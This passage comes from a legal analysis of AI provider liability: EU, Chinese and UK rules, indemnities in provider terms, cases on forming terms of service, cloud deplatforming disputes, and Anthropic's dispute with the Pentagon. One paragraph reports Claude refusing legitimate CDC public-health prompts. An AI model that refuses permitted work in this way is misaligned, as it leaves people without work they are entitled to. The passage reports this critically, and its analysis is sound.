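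Providers therefore have a good reason to prohibit high-risk uses in their terms, but the prohibition alone may not keep their product out of the high-risk category. Paul, Weiss (2026) explains that a product's documentation, programming examples and marketing also count under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The provider must exclude high-risk uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all of them. A company that forbids recruitment uses in its terms but advertises CV ranking on its website would not meet this requirement.

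Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, but branding also affects legal duties for ordinary ones. A shop that commissions a simple chatbot and offers it under the shop's own name must follow the Act's transparency rules.

### Marking and disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If a system generates text, images, audio or video, its provider must also mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect where it came from.

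Deployers must tell people directly about deepfakes, and about AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

The marking duty exempts standard editing and systems that do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. CMS reports that the Commission's final guidelines on transparency, published in July 2026, exempt spell-checking, noise reduction and minor cropping. Translations need marking because they are new content. The provider under the AI Act must therefore mark the translation and the new chapter in the novel request, and the altered picture in the photograph request. The summary in the report request is very likely new content too.

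If a provider argues that a translated text is still the user's information, a claimant might cite the guidelines' treatment of translations in response. However, the guidelines interpret a labelling rule and do not cover who is liable for a text.

The July 2026 amendments postponed some of the Act's duties and left others alone.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
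| Telling people they are dealing with AI; disclosing deepfakes and public-interest text | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, for systems new to the market since August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, for older systems | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on nudification tools | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

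The marking duty does not apply to content that was already available before August 2, 2026. CMS also notes that a high-risk system lawfully on the market before its deadline can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change.

### Fines and compensation

A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches, including those of Article 50, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent. The limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses.

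The colleague or the person accused of fraud receives none of this money, though either can complain to the authority that enforces the Act. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive to make damages claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. Compensation therefore still depends on national law, the GDPR and the product liability rules.

The authority and a court can therefore reach different results. A provider that has marked every output and documented its model may still have produced a defamatory summary. If the summary lacks a mark, that omission did not cause the false statement about a conviction or the resulting loss. The Act also leaves the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act unchanged, so a company's status as a provider under the Act does not determine whether it is a host under the Digital Services Act.

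### China: the service answers as producer

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, make the company that offers a generative AI service to the public responsible as the producer of online content. This includes companies that offer the service through a programming interface.

The Chinese measures place the duty on the company providing the service whether or not the user supplied the unlawful part, which a court would ask first under Section 230. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service illegally. The company must sign an agreement with its users setting out each side's rights and duties, but it cannot use that agreement to escape its own duties to the state.

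In an early case, in February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website whose image generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The website's operator said it got the images from another company's model through an interface, but the court still treated the operator as the service provider and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The court used copyright law to decide whether the pictures infringed, and the measures to assess how careful the operator should have been. The operator had offered no way to complain, no warning about infringement and no label on the images.

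### The United Kingdom: a power waiting for regulations

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 currently covers only some chatbots. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the Act applies to chatbots that search the internet, produce pornography or form part of a service where users share content. It generally does not cover a standalone chatbot that only generates its own answers. The media regulator, Ofcom, could therefore investigate X over Grok's pictures but could not investigate the separate Grok service in the same way.

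Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close this gap by making regulations that amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. It defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate such content, even if that is only a small part of the service. The regulations could extend to services based abroad and include rules on fraudulent advertising and the reporting of child abuse material.

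The power does not yet impose any of these duties. The UK's culture department (DCMS) opened a consultation on December 8, which it announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation runs until January 26, 2027, and regulations are due later that year. The planned rules would require providers to assess and reduce the risk that their service produces illegal content. Ofcom could fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

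For now, if two providers return the same illegal picture, only one may have duties under the Online Safety Act because its chatbot also searches the web. Other laws still apply to both, including the new offence of supplying a nudification tool. The planned duties concern illegal content, so they might not help the person in the report request, whose complaint is normally a civil matter.

### The White House framework

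In the United States, the dispute is partly over whether the federal government or the states may impose duties. The White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on March 20, 2026. According to Tran, the White House uses the framework to ask Congress for a single national standard and to advise against state laws that would hold developers responsible for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". States would keep their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

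These are recommendations for legislation. A developer cannot rely on them in court as if Congress had enacted them.

The arguments for the proposal are that a developer cannot control everything its customers do and that fifty different rules on misuse would be difficult to follow. However, a law on design often exists because of what users are likely to do. Tran cites California's SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. A company without one has broken its own duty, whatever the user did. Tran expects a specific requirement like this to survive, but thinks a developer could attack a broader duty to monitor users and adapt its safeguards by arguing that it really makes the developer liable for third parties.

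The wording matters a great deal in the photograph request. The colleague would say the claim is about a tool that undresses people on request, the developer would say it is about a user who broke the law, and both would be right. Unless Congress explained which description counts, the courts would have to decide. The proposal would not obviously help a developer in the report request, where the clerk's use is lawful.

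### Ownership and indemnities in the providers' terms

Contracts matter most between the companies. The table summarises US terms that four large companies had published by mid-2025. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, in this case a customer's liability to a copyright owner.

| Company | Output, as between company and customer | Copyright indemnity for output | Cap on the company's liability to a consumer |
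|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer owns it; OpenAI assigns any rights it has | Business and API customers | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic | Customer owns it; Anthropic assigns any rights it has | Commercial customers, for paid use | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Google | Google claims no ownership of new content | Cloud customers, for listed services | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
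| Microsoft | Microsoft claims no ownership | Business customers, for covered Copilot and Azure services | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free |

Such terms can change within weeks. The operator of Grok replaced its consumer terms dated September 11, 2026 with a new version on October 12.

In all four sets of terms, customers keep whatever rights they have in their input. The ownership clauses for output give customers less than they appear to, because a company can give up only the rights it has. In the request to translate a novel, the provider may have no claim to the translation, but the clause doesn't affect the author's rights in the story. The clause also doesn't prove that the user created the output. A provider might cite it when arguing for Section 230 protection, but a contract between the provider and the user cannot settle which of them wrote a statement about someone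 else.

The indemnities have similar conditions. A customer generally loses the protection in these situations:

- It knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe.
- It switched off or ignored filters, source citations or other safeguards.
- It had no right to use the material it uploaded.
- The claim arises from its own changes to the output or from using the output as a trade mark.

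Microsoft's additional technical conditions for some Azure services require the customer to adopt and document specified safeguards. Google's indemnity does not cover output that a customer keeps using after the copyright owner has complained.

The condition on uploads largely excludes the request to translate the novel, since even a business customer with an indemnity could not rely on it after uploading a novel it had no permission to translate. The indemnity is more useful when a model reproduces a picture from its training data that the customer had no reason to recognise. It does not normally cover defamation or privacy, so it would not help with the report request or the photograph request either.

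Business customers also commonly promise to indemnify the provider if their input or their breach of the rules leads to a claim. If the insurer uploaded papers it had no right to share, it might have to pay the provider's legal costs as well as its own.

### Caps and consumer exceptions

A provider's contract with a business customer usually caps the provider's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. OpenAI's business terms and Google's cloud terms exempt indemnities from the cap. This matters because a year's fees may not pay for the first months of a copyright lawsuit.

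The law restricts these clauses most when the customer is a consumer. In the EU and the UK, an unfair term in a standard consumer contract does not bind the consumer, and a business cannot use such a term to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Many American states let companies limit liability for ordinary carelessness but not for fraud or deliberate harm. These differences are one reason providers publish separate terms by region. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the consumer terms for Grok, include extra provisions for people in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

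### Use rules passed down through a cloud

A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud usually has no contact with the model's users, but it can still impose rules on them through the contracts in between.

Cloud platforms commonly set rules for using a model in one of two ways. On Bedrock, AWS requires customers to accept the developer's terms to access a third-party model, so a customer using Claude must accept Anthropic's commercial terms and acceptable-use policy. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft applies its own code of conduct to the customer. In both cases, the customer is responsible for ensuring that its employees and users follow the rules, and normally does so by including matching rules in its own terms.

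If the insurer's clerk made the photograph request with the insurer's Claude tool, the clerk would break the insurer's policy and the insurer would be responsible for a breach of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's easiest remedy would be to have the insurer's access suspended. Suing the clerk would be difficult because the clerk may never have agreed to anything with Anthropic. xAI's claim against Harwood is simpler because xAI says he accepted its terms himself.

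An indemnity may also come from the developer rather than the cloud company that bills the customer. When Anthropic introduced its copyright indemnity in January 2024, it included customers who used Claude through Bedrock. A customer who reads only AWS's promises for Amazon's own models could therefore rely on the wrong document. The deployer should check who gives the indemnity in each contract, who receives it and whether it covers the deployer's own customers.

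### People who never agreed

The colleague, the person accused of fraud and the novelist are not parties to the provider's contracts, so they are not bound by the liability cap, the arbitration clause or the statement that users are responsible for output.

But an affected person may have an account with the same company. Some of the people suing over Grok's pictures used X, and xAI argued that X's terms required them to sue in Texas. According to KQED, the plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up pages and had not shown who saw which version. One plaintiff had joined in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future changes. After the writer Ashley St. Clair went to court in New York over explicit images that Grok allegedly made of her, xAI also sued her in Texas under X's terms.

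Whether an account holder accepted the terms often depends on screen design. In August 2026, the court in *Skaggs* rejected xAI's Texas clause for lack of notice, and *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* (Goldman, 2026) describes the sign-up page's flaws. The page listed four ways to sign up, then the line "Already have an account? Sign in", and then the notice about the terms. The judge reasoned that new users would stop reading at the sign-in line because it did not concern them. The notice was in small light-grey text, with a white link, on a black background. The chat page put a similar notice at the bottom, below a large empty space.

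*Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) covers two later decisions. In *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, on October 22, a judge in the same California district refused to send a dispute about Grok subscriptions to arbitration, because customers could create an account without confirming they knew about the terms. A week earlier, in *Chen v. X Corp.*, a New York judge enforced X's Texas clause against a man who had clicked "Got It" on a notice of updated terms. Chen had no lawyer, and Goldman doubts that the button would survive a competent challenge.

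Grok's October 2026 terms send disputes to arbitration if the Texas clause is unenforceable. This fallback may help if a court objects to the choice of Texas, but not if the customer never accepted the terms, because it is part of the same contract. Goldman suggests an easy remedy, which is to put the notice above the sign-up buttons or, better, to require a second click to accept the terms.

### A business and its own chatbot

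In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had relied on the chatbot on Air Canada's website when booking flights after his grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot said he could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from an agent or representative, including a chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent, and that Moffatt did not have to check one page against another. The tribunal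 awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada also referred to its contract terms, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it did not involve a claim against the chatbot's supplier. Its reasoning is still a sound guide for a business that deploys a chatbot for customers, because the business chose the tool, benefited from it and knew its own policy. Whether the business can recover the money from its supplier depends on their contract. *Moffatt* is less useful to the person in the report request, who did not rely on the false statement.

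### A worked example

In 2027, an insurer pays a small software company €60,000 a year for a document assistant that carries the software company's name. The software company pays a model provider €24,000 a year. Each contract limits the supplier's liability to 12 months' fees but exempts copyright indemnities from that limit.

An insurer's AI assistant falsely states in a summary that a named person was convicted of fraud. The insurer cancels the person's policy and passes on the accusation, and a court orders it to pay €200,000. If both suppliers broke their contracts, the insurer can recover €60,000 from the software company, which can recover €24,000 of that from the model provider. In practice, either supplier may owe nothing because it disclaimed responsibility for accuracy.

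Second, the assistant illustrates a brochure with an image that copies a photographer's picture. Nobody at the insurer uploaded or recognised the picture. The photographer's claim costs the insurer €120,000, including legal fees. The software company has promised to indemnify the insurer, and the model provider has made the same promise to the software company, so the model provider ends up paying.

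Third, the software company, which has an annual turnover of €10 million, has failed to mark the assistant's output. Because it is a small business, it faces a maximum fine of €300,000, or 3 percent of its turnover. The authority fines it €100,000. A large company would face a maximum of at least €15 million for the same breach.

| Cost | Insurer | Software company | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
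| False summary, €200,000 | €140,000 | €36,000 | €24,000 |
| Copied illustration, €120,000 | €0 | €0 | €120,000 |
| AI Act fine, €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Total, €420,000 | €140,000 | €136,000 | €144,000 |

If the software company had switched off the model provider's copyright filter, the model provider's indemnity would no longer apply, but the software company's promise to the insurer still would. The software company would bear the €120,000, raising its total to €256,000 and reducing the model provider's to €24,000. A deployer that offers its customers a broader indemnity than it gets from its supplier has to cover the difference itself.

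The software company would also have trouble passing on the fine. The duty to mark the output was its own, many legal systems restrict contracts that shift a penalty to someone else, and liability for the summary has already used up the cap in its contract with the model provider.

None of these clauses reduces the €200,000 that the insurer owes to the person it wrongly treated as a fraudster. If the insurer became insolvent, that person could try to sue the software company or the model provider directly. The claim would need its own legal basis, such as defamation or data protection, but neither company could rely on its cap.

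## How far a provider may restrict what users do

Providers use their contracts to control what customers do, usually through an acceptable-use policy that lists forbidden uses. They must refuse some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material, and may refuse many lawful ones. American law leaves that choice almost entirely to the provider. European law also gives providers a good deal of freedom but is stricter about requiring clear terms, notice and reasons.

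Cloud companies were enforcing such policies long before they offered AI models, and their disputes show how much power the policies give them.

### Amazon removes WikiLeaks and Parler

In late 2010, while WikiLeaks was publishing classified American diplomatic cables, it moved its website to Amazon's cloud to withstand attacks that flooded the site with traffic. Amazon removed the site within days. *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) quotes the two clauses Amazon relied on. One required customers to "control all of the rights to the content" they stored, and the other required content that "will not cause injury to any person or entity".

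The first clause fit the cables poorly, because documents written by US officials generally have no copyright in the United States. The second gave Amazon more discretion, since content can injure someone without breaking any law. No court had ruled that WikiLeaks broke the law by publishing the cables, although its founder, Julian Assange, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence secrets.

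Senator Joe Lieberman claimed credit for the removal, while Amazon insisted that it had only enforced its terms. The difference matters because the US Constitution limits officials but not Amazon. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A customer who loses its hosting after a politician complains therefore has reason to look for evidence of threats.

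Parler, a social network that promoted itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter, sued AWS. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS's policy prohibited "illegal, harmful, or offensive" content, including anything "otherwise objectionable". Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke the policy, and it admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

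Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a serious breach. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument in its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) because the next clause let AWS terminate immediately, on notice, whenever it had a right to suspend the customer, and any breach gave it that right. Parler also claimed that AWS had acted to help Twitter, but AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service while the case continued. She did not dismiss Parler's claims, and the company later pursued them in state court after finding another host.

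A business that builds on somebody else's model can make Parler's mistake by reading the 30-day clause and overlooking the suspension clause beside it.

### Cloudflare changes its mind

Cloudflare mainly protects websites from attack and does not host most of the sites that use it. In August 2017, it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Gruber (2017) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explaining that the company could terminate users "at our sole discretion". Prince said the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its views. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare called for a framework that would be "clear, transparent, consistent and respectful of Due Process".

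In 2019, Cloudflare dropped the forum 8chan after a gunman apparently posted a statement there before a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas. According to the company's *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, earlier attackers had used the forum in the same way. 8chan had only hours to find another service.

*Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, by Prince and Starzak, concluded in August 2022 that the company should not have the power to cut off a website's security services. They compared doing so to a telephone company disconnecting someone for saying racist things. After Cloudflare cut off two websites, they wrote, authoritarian governments increasingly asked it to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own reasons back to it.

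Within days, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing people. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Cloudflare described an emergency threat to human life and complained that there was no legal procedure for dealing with one quickly. It also conceded that 8chan and the Daily Stormer had come back online after losing its services. Kiwi Farms also came back, and according to the extremism research network GNET, it stayed up during a later Cloudflare outage that disrupted X and ChatGPT.

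### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

The Guardian reported on August 6, 2025, that a unit of the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use, and it hired an outside law firm to investigate.

Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that on September 25 Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI services that the unit had been using. The company had reviewed its own accounts, internal documents and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the report without opening any of the customer's files. Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not see. He did not say how much notice the ministry had received.

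| Customer | Ground for removal | Notice | Result | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Rights in the content; injury to others | Unclear | Lost Amazon's hosting | None |
| Parler, 2021 | Harmful or offensive content | About a day; AWS said it had complained earlier | Went offline, later found another host | Injunction refused |
| Daily Stormer, 2017 | Cloudflare's sole discretion | Unclear | Came back online | None |
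| 8chan, 2019 | Links to mass shootings | Hours | Came back online | None |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Emergency threat to life | Unclear | Came back online | None |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Mass surveillance of civilians | No period published | Lost specified storage and AI services | None |

### Refusing to store and refusing to generate

In each of these cases, the company acted first and only Parler asked a court to intervene. The cases show that cloud companies have great practical power over lawful content, but are weaker evidence of the companies' legal rights. Rothstein's order was preliminary and depended on a contract that Parler had admittedly broken.

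A single refusal to generate text does less damage than removing a website. Removal takes away something the customer has already made, but a user who is refused a chapter still has the manuscript and can write the chapter unaided. The provider also has a better reason to refuse, because its own system would have to produce the words. Prince and Starzak's principle that the organisations closest to content are best placed to judge it supports this. Cloudflare keeps wide discretion over content it hosts and very little over sites it only protects, and a company that generates a text is closer to that text than Cloudflare is to either.

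Suspending an account, like the removal of Parler, stops lawful work as well as forbidden work, and the user may lose access to saved files. Prince and Starzak say Cloudflare would not automatically cut off a shopping platform with millions of customers because one of its shops broke the rules. Microsoft likewise disabled particular subscriptions. If one clerk at the insurer makes the photograph request, a provider following these examples would ask the insurer to stop that clerk before suspending the insurer.

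### What AI providers prohibit

AI companies' policies restrict both uses that are usually illegal and lawful uses that the companies do not want to support. The examples in the table come from policy versions dated between December 2024 and October 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

| Policy | Usually illegal | Often lawful, but prohibited or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, malicious hacking | Political campaigning, real-money gambling, tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement |
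| Anthropic, September 2025 | Child abuse material, fraud, help with weapons of mass destruction | Sexually explicit writing, campaign messages targeted at individuals using their data |
| Google, December 2024 | Child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, malware | Pornography, hate speech that is lawful in the United States |
| xAI, January 2025 | Child abuse material, fraud | Pornographic depictions of real people, even if they consent |

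All four companies would prohibit the photograph request if it made the colleague's picture pornographic, though xAI's rule shows that a prohibition achieves little without a working filter. The request to translate the novel breaks rules against copyright infringement, assuming that the translation infringes. The report request breaks no rule because the clerk wants an ordinary summary, so the provider's remedy there is a more accurate model rather than an acceptable-use policy.

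Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes where the benefits outweigh the harm. These exceptions help novelists and historians, but the provider must judge a purpose that the user may have invented.

Providers also write different policies for different customers. Some terms passed down to an application's users may be stricter than the developer's own, while others are looser, as in Anthropic's contracts for national security work.

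### How providers enforce their rules

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes three layers of control in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a policy. The first two work during the request, while the policy mostly gives the company a right to act afterwards.

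A provider can choose between several responses:

- **Refusal.** The model or a filter declines the request. The user knows this has happened, though often not why.
- **Altered output.** The model leaves out part of the answer, softens it, or adds a warning. This can be more useful than a refusal, but a user who is not told may mistake an incomplete answer for a full one.
- **Suspension.** The provider closes the account for a time or switches off a feature, often after repeated refusals.
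- **Ban.** The provider ends the contract and tries to stop the user from opening another account.

Suspensions and bans may begin with automated scanning of prompts and files, so the user might never have been refused anything.

Providers sometimes block legitimate use by mistake, even when the customer is a government agency. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A question about a dangerous pathogen means something different when an epidemiologist asks it, but a filter built for the general public cannot easily detect the difference. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, whereas a small customer asking the same question may have only an online form for reporting a refusal.

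Silently altering an answer is the hardest practice to defend. If a user asks for a full translation of an uploaded report and the model drops a violent passage without saying so, the provider has created a misleading document. A refusal would have been safer for both the user and the provider.

### Limits in the United States

Under the American principle of freedom of contract, a private company may by default decide what to sell and on what terms. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Prager University v. Google* (2020) that YouTube did not become subject to it merely by opening its platform to the public.

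Section 230(c)(2) also protects providers from liability when they voluntarily and in good faith restrict material that they consider "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Because the statute says "considers", the test is mostly what the provider believed. "Otherwise objectionable" is broad, but in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that it did not cover blocking a competitor's software to gain a commercial advantage.

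Subsection (c)(2) refers to "material", whereas subsection (c)(1) protects companies only for information from another content provider. An AI company could therefore keep its (c)(2) protection for its model's refusals even if it lost its (c)(1) protection for the model's output. A claimant could answer that a company cannot restrict access to text that does not exist. Courts have not settled this. Providers rarely need the defence, because a user who did not get an answer seldom has a claim.

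A user is more likely to have a claim over a lost account than over a refused answer. *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 California ruling on moderation by AI, dealt with a suspended account. According to Morrison Foerster, the court held that Section 230 protected X even though it had allegedly used AI to choose which account to suspend. X is a social network, but the case is closer to a suspended chatbot account than to a refused answer.

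A provider can still be liable for breaking its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed contract claims over scam advertisements to proceed because Meta's alleged duty came from its terms, not from its position as a publisher. By the same reasoning, a provider that promised 30 days' notice before closing an account could not use Section 230 to avoid that promise. Most providers promise much less and reserve the right to suspend users immediately. State laws against discrimination, such as California's Unruh Act, also apply, so a provider cannot turn a customer away because of race or religion.

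Legislatures could try to force providers to serve everyone. Florida and Texas tried something similar in 2021 with laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority nevertheless explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely because it wants a better balance of opinions.

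How far *Moody* extends to AI models is uncertain. A provider can argue that deciding what its own model will write is more expressive than arranging other people's posts. But the majority did not consider feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett wondered whether an AI's decisions still count as human expression. The judge in *Garcia* was also unwilling, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

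The free-speech argument can also weaken a provider's defense under Section 230(c)(1). If the output is the company's own expression, it is harder to describe as information from another content provider. The Third Circuit used *Moody* this way against TikTok in *Anderson*. A provider that expects to rely on Section 230(c)(1) in one case should therefore be careful about what it says on *Moody* in another.

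### Limits in the European Union and Germany

The Digital Services Act limits how intermediaries enforce their rules, but it does not require them to accept particular lawful content. Under Article 14, an intermediary must explain its restrictions clearly, including any decisions it leaves to algorithms. It must apply them objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' freedom of expression and other fundamental rights.

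Under Article 17, a host that removes a user's content, or suspends the service or the account because of that content, must normally give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the facts, the law or contract term, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, meaning hosts that also disseminate users' content to the public. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not decide them solely by software. The user can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, but its decision binds neither side. Small companies are largely exempt.

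These Digital Services Act rules protect a user whose post X removes, because X is an online platform. A private chatbot does not publish what its users upload, so Articles 20 and 21 do not normally apply. Articles 14 and 17 are more likely to apply if the provider stores prompts and files in an account. Suspending the account because of an uploaded file looks like a decision about information the user provided, so the user can demand reasons. It is less clear that the articles cover a refusal to write something, since the provider has removed nothing. The user would have to argue that the refusal amounts to a partial suspension of the service. If Hacker, Engel and Mauer are right that a standalone chatbot falls outside the Act, the user would need another legal basis.

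The EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 depends less on how lawyers classify the service. It treats a standard term in a consumer contract as unfair if, contrary to good faith, the term creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Its list of suspect terms includes those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds. A "sole discretion" clause like Cloudflare's would be open to challenge in a consumer contract, but the directive does not protect business customers like Parler.

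On July 29, 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided two cases brought by Facebook users whose posts the company had removed as hate speech. The court accepted that Facebook could prohibit legal posts, as long as it had an objective reason and did not act arbitrarily. But Facebook's terms had to guarantee that it would tell users about a removal at least afterwards and about a planned account suspension beforehand, give reasons, let them respond, and then decide again. The terms contained no such guarantee, so the court held the relevant clauses invalid and ordered Facebook to restore the posts.

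The users won those cases on procedural grounds, because Facebook's terms did not promise notice and a hearing. If the terms had, Facebook might have been free to remove the same posts, so the rulings do not establish a right to say anything lawful on Facebook.

A German court might demand less of a chatbot provider, because refusing a prompt does not silence anybody in public. The argument for strict requirements is stronger when the provider suspends an account, especially if the user has kept months of work there.

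### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most customers have to accept a provider's rules or leave. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tried to change Anthropic's. It had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic had relaxed its policy for this work to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

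According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the prohibitions in Anthropic's policy were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025, the department began insisting on the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions.

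Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. On March 3, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to two cases.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked but could not punish one for its views.

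On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion. The case depended on a 2018 procurement law that defines supply chain risk to include the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

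Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority therefore accepted the developer's ordinary influence over its model as a security risk. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

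Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had written and enforced its restrictions openly. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, takes her side in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns technology suppliers that ordinary licensing terms may now count against them. On the other side, Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

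The majority was right that a developer can change a model's behaviour through training, but that is true of every developer, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than the alternatives. Anthropic differed from the others because it would not accept the term. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that keeps any restriction the department dislikes risks the same treatment.

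On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. A few days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, only the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Lin set aside the other designation, and the appeals court said it did not dispute her conclusions under the narrower statute.

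The dispute does not establish that providers must accept every lawful use. Even the government's position was that it could refuse to buy from a company that restricts lawful uses. An affected person might cite the ruling to show that a developer keeps control over a model after supplying it. The ruling concerns procurement, so this would be an argument by analogy and not a precedent on liability.

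### Should a large provider have to serve everyone?

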